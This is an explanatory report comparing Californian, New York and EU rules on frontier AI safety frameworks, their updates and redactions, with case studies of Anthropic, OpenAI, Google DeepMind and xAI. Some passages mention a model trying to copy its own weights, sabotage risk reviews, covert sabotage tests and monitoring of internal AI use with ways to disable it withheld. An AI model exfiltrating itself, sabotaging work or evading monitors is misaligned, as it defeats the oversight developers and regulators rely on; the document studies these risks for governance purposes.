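The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the EU market. A framework is confirmed once everyone whose approval the company's internal rules require has approved it. If the company notified the Commission on 1 March 2027 and planned a release on 22 March, it would have to confirm the framework by 8 March. Under Measure 1.4, it would then have five business days, until 15 March, to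 give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework. If it planned the release for September instead, the deadline for confirmation would be 29 March.

The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. In the March example, the Office would receive the framework about a week before release but might not see the test results until three weeks after. The company does not have to wait for the Office's approval to release the model.

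### The three regimes compared

| Topic | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, and evasion of control, above a set scale of harm | Same as California | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation, plus any other systemic risks the signatory identifies |
| Thresholds | Describe the approach to setting and assessing them | Describe in detail how the company sets and assesses them | Define measurable tiers, including one not yet reached, and justify them |
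| Forecasts | None | None | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier already reached |
| Internal use | Describe the approach; send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Describe in detail; send the state similar summaries | Take internal use into account in the framework, and proceed with it only if the risks are acceptable |
| Governance | Describe the approach | Describe in detail | Assign oversight, management, monitoring and assurance across the company |
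| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office, in full; the public, in summary and only where necessary |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state and international rules on frontier AI use similar methods, such as safety protocols, risk assessment and mitigation, but differ in what they govern. The table shows that the three regimes do differ in the risks they cover. Their methods look less similar than the study suggests, because they require a developer to write quite different things under similar headings.

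The difference is clearest for thresholds. A threshold that rests on the conclusion of the developer's own experts might be enough for California. In New York the developer would have to add details, such as who the experts are and which tests they run. A signatory to the Code would need a measurable threshold and would have to justify where it is set. New York would not require that justification, so a developer could comply there by thoroughly describing a bad threshold.

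The Code is also more specific about security, because it sets a minimum range of attackers a developer should be able to stop. A signatory must plan for insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights, and for an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must add other attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, if it expects them. The Code exempts a model from these security requirements if a more capable one is publicly available to download.

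California's rules are stronger in two respects. Anyone can read a framework published under them, including rival developers and the company's own staff, and any of these readers may notice if the company doesn't do what it promised. The EU Code is demanding because of the justifications it requires, but people outside the AI Office may never see them.

California's other advantage is that its summaries cover risks from the internal use of any frontier model, including one the company never releases. As METR reads the Commission's guidelines, the AI Act covers an internal model if it comes from the same large training run as a model on the EU market. A model from an entirely new run that the company used only to write its own software would seem to fall outside that rule.

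### One document for several laws

METR first published its sample framework in April 2025, based on a draft of the Code. It revised the document in August to match the final text, and again in November to cover SB 53. The sample is written in the voice of an imaginary developer and is in the public domain, so companies can copy it. A key shows where each passage comes from: the specific items in Measure 1.1 or the AI Act, the Code's general requirement to describe safety processes, SB 53, or none of these. Footnotes cite the relevant clauses of SB 53.

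According to METR's markings, much of the text can serve both the EU Code and California's SB 53. METR wrote the passage on risk tiers for the Code, but it also covers SB 53's item on thresholds. The passages on safeguards and on the decision to proceed cover two more SB 53 items. METR's rules for updating a Model Report also set out when a modified model needs new disclosures.

Only a few passages address California's requirements alone. METR added a list of the standards and industry practices that the developer follows, and a check on whether a model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, because the Code's list of four risks does not mention those crimes. The longest addition is an outline for the quarterly reports on internal use. SB 53 does not specify what the assessments behind those reports should cover, so METR proposed its own list, including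 how many staff can use each unreleased model and any examples of worrying behaviour.

The gaps in the sample are mostly in the European parts. METR supplies headings for the forecasts but leaves the dates and probabilities blank, because only a real developer can estimate them. It also leaves the manipulation tier blank, with a note that the developer should define a measurable one. METR did write tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control, so it may have left this one blank because nobody yet has a good way to measure how dangerous a model's ability to persuade is.

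METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either regime and does not consider it state-of-the-art, as the Code requires. The November version also came out before New York finished rewriting the RAISE Act. The Code asks only for a "high-level description" of many processes, so a passage that satisfies the AI Office could lack the detail New York requires. A single framework for all three regimes would need that detail as well as the justifications the Code requires.

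### What developers had in 2025, and what has changed

In 2025, leading developers mostly relied on policies they had written for their own purposes. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code's measures with the documents of eight companies. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The versions from Anthropic and OpenAI came out before the final Code, and Meta's came out four days after it.

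Since then, at least one company has written a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and kept its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the Code. This arrangement accommodates different audiences, since California requires a public document and the AI Office is entitled to an unredacted one.

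OpenAI's text combines the two sets of definitions. It takes its four risk categories from the Code and places California's list of crimes under loss of control. OpenAI refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", while California also counts serious injuries. This difference may not matter, because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm.

The document sets three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on that risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on how people use a model at scale, but it is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which lets a company omit tiers only for risks other than these four. The version for the AI Office may contain a manipulation tier that the summary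 leaves out.

The public document also contains no forecast of when OpenAI's models will reach the next tier. The Code requires one in the full framework but does not expressly require it in the summary. If other signatories also leave out their forecasts, outsiders will not be able to compare them or check later whether they were right.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Code cannot be the only reason for the changes. The institute also found that the new frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A signatory could reply that the Code requires tiers to be "measurable" but doesn't say they must be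 numerical. The AI Office will have to decide whether a tier such as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", part of OpenAI's second level for hacking, is measurable enough.

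## When must a framework be updated, and how must changes be explained?

California lets a developer change its framework at any time, even to weaken it, if it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives a reason. Signatories of the EU Code must log every change, keep the framework in line with the state of the art, and check at least once a year whether they have followed it.

### California's annual review and 30-day rule

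California law requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A review can end without any change, and the developer does not have to publish its findings or announce that the review took place.

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must also publish the modified framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. SB 53 does not define "material", but in other areas of American law, a fact is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important to a decision. Dropping all outside testing would meet that test, while changing the head of safety's job title would not.

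Many changes fall between these two. Suppose a company has promised that an outside firm "will" test its safeguards, and it changes the word to "may". The company could call this a clarification. The Attorney General could reply that the company can now skip the test without breaking the law, which it could not do before. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, because SB 53 makes a framework's commitments legally binding, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for AI companies' staff. It is harder to say what happens if a company makes ten small edits over a year, none of them material on its own.

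The law sets no standard for the justification either. A truthful explanation that the test cost too much, or that competitors do not run one, would probably be enough. The company does not have to mark the passages it changed or keep the old version online, so a reader can't compare the two versions without a saved copy of the old one.

SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its framework, as long as the new version still covers the ten required topics. A reasonable argument for allowing this is that some promises turn out to be mistaken, and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make very few. But the duty to explain the change publicly is then the law's only real check on a developer that wants to promise less.

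New York's rules are probably much the same, since the RAISE Act follows SB 53 so closely.

### Changelogs and assessments under the EU Code

Measure 1.3 of the Code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, requires a changelog for every framework update, whether or not the change is material. The changelog must describe how and why the company changed the framework, and include a version number and date. Changing "will" to "may" would therefore require an entry and a reason.

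The Code also requires a "Framework assessment" every 12 months, counted from the day the company places its model on the market. The company must do one sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, or will do so. The Code gives three examples:

- the company is going to change how it develops models, in a way that could foreseeably make their risks unacceptable;
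- a serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, suggests that the risks are already unacceptable;
- the risks have changed or are likely to, for instance because a safeguard is becoming less effective or a model has gained new abilities.

An incident involving another company's model can therefore trigger an assessment. If criminals used a rival's similar model to shut down a hospital's computers, a signatory might have to reassess its own framework months before its annual assessment was due.

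An assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it develops, sells and uses them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it records each time it did not follow the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and identifies what it must do to keep following it. If the company finds a risk of future breaches in either part, it must write a remediation plan.

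SB 53 does not require a developer to list its own breaches. Such a list would be very useful to a regulator, but the AI Office may not receive it automatically, because Measure 1.4, which gives the Office each update within five business days, does not mention the assessment. The Office could request it under its general power to demand information. The public has no right to see it under either measure.

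Signatories also have less freedom to weaken their frameworks. Updates must keep a framework "at least state-of-the-art", so a company that dropped a safeguard its competitors still used would have trouble defending the change. If the leading companies all dropped it, the AI Office would find it harder to object.

### A promise rewritten before a release

Suppose a company uses one framework for both California and the EU. It has promised that an outside firm will test the security of its servers before it releases any model above its hacking threshold. It plans to release such a model on 21 June 2027. On 7 June it learns that the firm cannot finish until August. On 10 June its board approves a new version of the framework, in which the company promises the test within 90 days after release.

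| Date | What happens | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | The company learns that it will miss the test | The old promise binds; no duty to tell anyone | Grounds for an early assessment of adequacy and adherence |
| 10 June | The board approves the new promise | The 30 days begin | The update needs a changelog entry; the five business days begin |
| 17 June | | | Last day to give the AI Office the new version |
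| 21 June | The company releases the model | Transparency report due | Model Report normally due; the company must have found the risks acceptable |
| 10 July | | Last day to publish the new version and the justification | |

For 19 days after the release, Californians could be reading a promise the company has already broken. SB 53 does not make clear whether the old promise still binds the company on 21 June. The company could argue that the law defines a framework as the company's documented protocols, which the board changed on 10 June. It could add that a 30-day deadline for publishing a change makes little sense unless the change can take effect before it is published.

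The Attorney General could point out that a single sentence of the law requires a developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. This suggests that the public should be able to read the version the company is following. Otherwise, a company accused of a breach could produce an internal amendment from the week before in its defence. This reading would serve the law's purpose better, but the wording of the 30-day rule favours the company.

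Even if the company won that argument, the Attorney General could still call its public statements misleading. The transparency report due on 21 June must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework for this model, and the risk would arise if the report did not mention that the test was missing while the website still promised one. The law does excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company could avoid both problems by publishing the new framework before the release. If it had released the model on 9 June, before the board's vote, the old promise would clearly have bound it, and nothing in SB 53 excuses a breach because the developer later rewrote its framework.

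Under the EU Code, the new version probably replaces the old one when the company confirms it on 10 June. The release is only 11 days later, but the Code's two-week deadline for confirming a framework is in the measure on creating one, so it probably does not apply to updates. The company would find it harder to show that a framework without the earlier test is still state-of-the-art, and that the risks of releasing the model untested are acceptable. The AI Office would receive the new version and the company's reasons by 17 June.

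### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has left the clearest public record of revisions. It publishes a changelog for its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and keeps the earlier versions online. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than California's 30-day rule.

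Some of the changes have been narrow. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, had to stop. Until then it had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic explained that it expected misuse to come mainly from users who got round a model's filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. It called the change a minor revision to a footnote, but the change weakened a security commitment in the same month that Anthropic first applied the standard to its models. In a framework required by statute, the change would probably have counted as material, since SB 53 specifically requires developers to describe how they protect model weights from internal parties.

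The largest change to Anthropic's framework came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The previous version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

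In the current version, Anthropic firmly promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are worse. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

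Under the rewrite, Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers the most capable models and has significant redactions.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the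 research organisation RAND judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

The 30-day rule did not apply to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, because Anthropic treats the policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Anthropic explained the rewrite at length, though California law did not require it to. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the policy, because it covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

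### Google DeepMind and xAI

Other developers have explained their changes less fully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that several commitments had become weaker without clear justification.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety arguments through further testing, but now says it "may" update them if necessary. The new version lets the company consider how little risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models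 already pose.

xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards between February and August 2025. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, and changed this to "may notify". The August version was stronger in one respect, however. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, describes the February text in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as a draft consisting largely of placeholders. The August version added a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a particular test.

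Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may change its public text without changing what it does, and that some of the original promises may have been badly designed. Without a changelog, an outsider cannot tell whether either explains a revision. Both companies have signed the Code's safety chapter, so the AI Office should now receive a reason with every revision, even if the public does not. METR's survey shows that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework already includes an update rule close to Measure 1.3, with yearly assessments of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is following it.

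### Are the developers' reasons good ones?

Anthropic's point about ambiguous thresholds is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to withdraw the promise to pause, because Anthropic reports that it applied the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The argument about competitors matters more. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Gallagher reports a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that they had them could force a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

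Critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is hard. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The old promise was less absolute than its opening suggested. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The new version is still weaker, because it makes this exception the general rule.

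Both sides agree that one company's promise to pause is hard to keep while its competitors are free to continue. Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, and Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all frontier developers. SB 53 does little about this problem. A developer could remove a pause commitment from its statutory framework and meet the duty to give a justification by writing that its competitors had never made one.

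A developer can also reinterpret its framework without changing the text, in which case there may be no modification to publish. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a safeguard in its Preparedness Framework applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the company had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

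## What may a developer leave out of the published version?

California and New York let a developer remove passages from its published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to obey another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Neither state requires it to file that text with an official. Under the EU Code, the AI Office sees the whole framework, but the public may get only a summary or nothing.

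### California's redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f) of SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, covers every document that a developer publishes to comply with the section, so it applies to transparency reports as well as frameworks. A developer may make redactions that are "necessary" for any of these purposes:

- protecting its own trade secrets;
- protecting its own cybersecurity;
- protecting public safety;
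- protecting the national security of the United States;
- complying with federal or state law.

These purposes overlap. Suppose a government laboratory helps a company test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device, and the government classifies the results. Publishing them would be illegal, could harm national security and might endanger the public, so the company could cite three grounds for redacting them.

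SB 53 does not let a developer redact information merely because it is embarrassing, or because publishing it would cost the company sales even though no competitor could use it. The trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets. If a developer had promised a cloud provider to keep the layout of the provider's data centres confidential, it could not redact the layout on the ground of complying with the law, because the promise is only a contract. It would need another ground, such as cybersecurity. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

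The statute does not define "necessary", but the word suggests that a redaction should remove no more than its purpose requires. An imaginary framework might contain this sentence:

> Two engineers must approve any request to copy model weights, except during an outage, when one engineer can approve it alone.

Knowing about the exception would help a thief, who could wait for an outage or cause one. The two-person rule is a common precaution, so publishing it would reveal little. The company could therefore redact the exception but would struggle to justify redacting the rule. It might argue that nobody can be sure what an attacker will find useful, and a judge could be reluctant to overrule a company's security staff on that point.

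The published version would also need a note on the "character and justification" of the missing text, such as "an exception to this rule, withheld to protect our weights". The law requires the note only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If mentioning an exception would prompt attackers to look for it, the company could refer to "a detail of our access controls" instead. This limit is sensible, but a company could interpret it so broadly that readers would learn almost nothing from its notes.

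The clause does not specify when the five-year retention period begins, though the date of publication is the natural choice. On that reading, a company that published a framework in 2026 could delete its record of the redacted passages in 2031, even if it was still selling the models they concerned.

### New York's copy, and the access it gave up

The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. The clause should matter more in New York, because companies must give more detail there and so have more to redact. If a company left the sensitive parts of its access controls out of its framework instead of redacting them, the Attorney General could object that the Act provides for redaction in that situation.

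The redaction clause in the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 was wider in one respect, because it also let a developer remove text to protect the privacy of employees or customers. A developer could have withheld trade secrets from the public, but the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would have had access to the safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.

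The 2026 rewrite dropped that right of access. That right may have been the most important check on redactions that New York lost, because an official with both versions could have compared them in an afternoon.

### What the AI Office sees, and what the public sees

The EU Code lets signatories withhold much less from the regulator than from the public. Besides its unredacted framework, a signatory must give the AI Office each Model Report without redactions, "unless they are required by national security laws" (Measure 7.7 of the text by Samwald and colleagues). An American company could withhold the classified nuclear results in the earlier example from the AI Office, but it could not use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold a training method.

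This access is incomplete because a signatory must include reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company that has signed a strict confidentiality agreement with its tester might therefore be unable to pass on the tester's full report, though it would still have to give the Office its own relevant results.

The Code provides that, in return for this access, the Office will handle the information it receives in line with Article 78 of the AI Act. That article requires the Commission, and others involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must keep it secure. The protection has exceptions taken from EU trade secret law, for example where someone reveals wrongdoing in the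 public interest.

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a signatory to publish summarised versions of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Otherwise, the documents can stay confidential. California instead requires publication by default, and developers must justify each removal.

The AI Office has the stronger case for publication when a model is new and more capable, because outside scrutiny is most useful then. A signatory could argue that publication is unnecessary because the Office already has the full text and can assess the risks itself. The Office could reply that outside researchers often notice problems that a small regulator misses, and that a recital requires readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

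A company that does publish may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information". That term is broader than "trade secret" and would probably cover a planned price or an awkward exchange with a customer. The company does not have to mark or explain the removals. The summary of a Model Report must at least describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the Code sets no such minimum for a framework summary.

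The Code also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. A signatory may use one of its own models as the reference if that model went on the market before the Code was published, or if it fully assessed the model's risks, found them acceptable, and sent the AI Office the Model Report. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

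A company that releases a small, cheap version of last year's model need not publish a summary of its Model Report if it foresees no materially different way the new model could cause harm and the model meets the Code's other conditions. The exemption for frameworks is narrower because all of the company's models must qualify. A company whose models become more capable each year will rarely be able to use it.

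### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so a California court would probably turn to the state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Under that Act, information is a trade secret if its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it has actual or potential economic value because the public, or others who could profit from it, do not generally know it.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets a similar test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of material, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. New York never adopted the uniform act, and its courts use an older definition that covers information a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know it.

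In all three places, the information's value has to come from being secret. A company's promise to test every model might earn it a great deal of customer trust, but only if customers know about the promise. A developer can also hardly call a safeguard secret once several others have described it in their published frameworks.

These tests give quite different results for different parts of a framework. An imaginary company's full text might contain these four passages:

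- **Threshold:** a model reaches the company's cyber threshold when it solves half of a set of hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours.
- **Elicitation:** before testing, the company trains the model for 2,000 steps on solved challenges and gives it a custom tool for searching code.
- **Weight security:** an alarm sounds if more than 50 gigabytes leave the weight servers in an hour.
- **Veto:** the chief risk officer can stop any release, and only the board can overrule that decision.

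The threshold is probably not a trade secret in either California or the EU. A competitor gains little from learning when another company will add safeguards, and developers already publish this kind of information. Anthropic, for example, describes its tiered system for evaluating capabilities in the framework it uses for SB 53. A developer would have a better case for withholding the hacking challenges themselves. If they were public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model might then score well by reproducing memorized answers.

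The elicitation passage is a much better candidate for redaction. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, and a training method that does this in a test might also improve a commercial product. If the company shares the method with only a few staff and requires its testers to keep it confidential, the method would probably meet both the Californian and the European test. But the company would find it hard to show that it needed to remove the whole passage. It could remove the number of steps and the design of the tool and still tell readers that it trains the model before testing it. Readers need that information to tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers made little effort.

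The alarm setting has little value to a competitor, so the company would do better to justify redacting it on cybersecurity grounds. A thief who knew the limit could copy 49 gigabytes an hour and take a terabyte in about 21 hours without setting off the alarm. The company could still safely disclose that it limits and monitors outgoing data.

A developer would struggle to justify redacting an officer's power to veto a release. Rivals gain nothing from knowing who can stop a release, and the information does not help anyone break into a server. There might be grounds to withhold the officer's name if publishing it exposed that person to threats, but a framework needs only the job title. A signatory of the Code would have more room to omit the passage from its summary as commercially sensitive, though that claim would be weak.

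### Nobody in California checks the redactions

SB 53 makes no one responsible for comparing the published framework with the full one. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but not the unredacted framework. The Attorney General can enforce the law but sees only the published version, and would need to begin an investigation or a lawsuit to get the redacted text. The duty to keep that text for five years is useful mainly because it preserves evidence for an investigation or lawsuit.

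Employees may be the most likely people to expose an improper redaction. If a company labelled a passage a trade secret when it described a test the company had stopped running, some of its safety staff would probably know. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report the company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the Act. In Illinois, the independent auditors who start work in 2028 will presumably also need to read the unredacted framework.

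The public cannot easily obtain from the state what a company has withheld. The California Public Records Act lets people request state records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks, and reports from protected employees. The legislature reasoned that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemptions do not mention unredacted frameworks, since the state does not routinely hold them. If the Attorney General obtained one in an investigation, the general exemption for investigative files would probably apply.

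New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. The exemption seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to summaries under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct provisions for both duties, so New York probably moved one clause and forgot to update the reference. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway.

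The public will get some information in aggregate. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies or disclosing their trade secrets. New York's first such report is due in 2028.

In the EU, anyone may ask the Commission for a document it holds, including a Model Report. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist could more easily argue that there is such an interest if the model had already caused serious harm.

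### Redactions so far

The best-documented redactions are in Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic produces these reports under its voluntary policy, so SB 53's redaction clause may not apply to them, but they still show how a developer handles the same choices about what to redact.

In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It gave the same two reasons, with small changes, in its reports on the models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

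This standard is looser than SB 53's because commercially sensitive information need not be a trade secret to be redacted. But it is also stricter, because Anthropic weighs the commercial harm against the public benefit, while SB 53 lets a company make any redaction needed to protect a real trade secret, even if the public would have gained a lot from the information.

An outside organisation, METR, checked the redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that the model would secretly undermine the work of the people using it. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including the five passages removed from the public version, and attributed four of the removals to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons".

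METR found that one of the four redacted passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. That redaction might well not be allowed under SB 53, which does not permit developers to redact information merely because it is sensitive. METR would also have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

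This is fairly good evidence that the five redactions were reasonable, because METR had seen the redacted text and was willing to criticise other parts of the report. But the review was voluntary, and a company with worse redactions would have less reason to ask for one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers all its models, contains a larger redaction. The company removed an entire appendix, including its title, citing "public safety considerations" in a footnote. Readers cannot tell whether the appendix concerns biology, hacking or something else. To make the same redaction in a document that SB 53 required, Anthropic would have to argue that even naming the subject was dangerous.

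The same report is more open about model security. It lists ten controls, including hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The description of one control, a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights, contains a marked redaction. Anthropic also states that these controls are not meant to stop nation-state attackers with novel methods. Now that one large developer has published this much, its competitors will find it harder to claim that cybersecurity requires them to withhold a similar list.

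By August, Anthropic was withholding more about the same controls. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. A plausible reason is that a list of the controls with caveats would show an attacker where to begin. But the redaction also leaves customers unable to judge whether the caveats concern minor exceptions or the most important protections.

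Anthropic was more precise about its monitoring of internal AI use. According to rud.is, it published the share of traffic that each monitor checks, including only 0.2% of the kind that produced several cyber incidents. It withheld simple ways to disable the monitoring, in part to keep them out of data that might train future models. This seems close to what "necessary" should mean, because the company disclosed an unflattering figure and removed only the instructions for exploiting the weakness.

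The August report also left out one incident entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had a copy of its Mythos 5 model review a draft and gave it access to internal documents, chat channels and code. According to the review, the redacted incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not restore the incident.

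Anthropic's own model is an unusual choice for assessing the company's candour, and the review took only 24 minutes. But the criticism went against Anthropic's interests and was specific enough for an outside reviewer with access to check. Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a news story that Webull carried.

Developers can also have text removed from other people's reports. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR redacted from a report after sharing it with OpenAI. The removed material included details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. SB 53's clause would not cover such removals, because it applies only to documents the developer publishes to comply with the law.

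### Information that a company never writes down

A company must describe and justify a redaction only when it has written text and then removed it, so a company that writes in general terms has nothing to justify. Google DeepMind did something similar when it replaced the names of its three councils with a general phrase. If it had blacked out the names in a framework required by statute, it would have needed a ground for doing so, and none of the grounds in SB 53 fits well.

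OpenAI's public framework also summarises a fuller one that the company maintains under the EU Code. The Attorney General could argue that the fuller text is the real framework, and that OpenAI should mark and justify everything it left out of the public one. OpenAI could answer that SB 53 requires it to publish "a" framework covering ten topics, not every safety document it holds. The statute's wording supports OpenAI's reading, as long as the public document accurately describes what the company does.

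METR's reviews suggest that omissions can matter more than redactions. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR found that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. But Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment. METR downgraded one concern about the model's training from significant to minor and dropped another.

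METR also learned that Anthropic's tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse on them than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had never put any of this in the report, so the public version left it out without a redaction to mark the omission. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows the pattern more clearly. That section of Anthropic's February report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

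METR, which saw the survey questions, pointed out that the lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic also told METR that one participant had not directly answered the question, so METR considered the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

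Some omissions are accidental. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report. No rule about redactions could have helped readers in February, because the company had not yet found the problem.

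Anthropic once proposed a transparency law that would have dealt with deliberate omissions more directly than SB 53. It would have required companies to identify briefly any "redactions or omissions", while SB 53 mentions only redactions. The draft was also more generous to companies than SB 53, because it allowed them to withhold "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets. A duty to identify omissions would need limits, since every document omits almost everything a company knows. It could apply to particular items. For instance, a company could be required to state that it has a numerical threshold and has chosen not to publish it.

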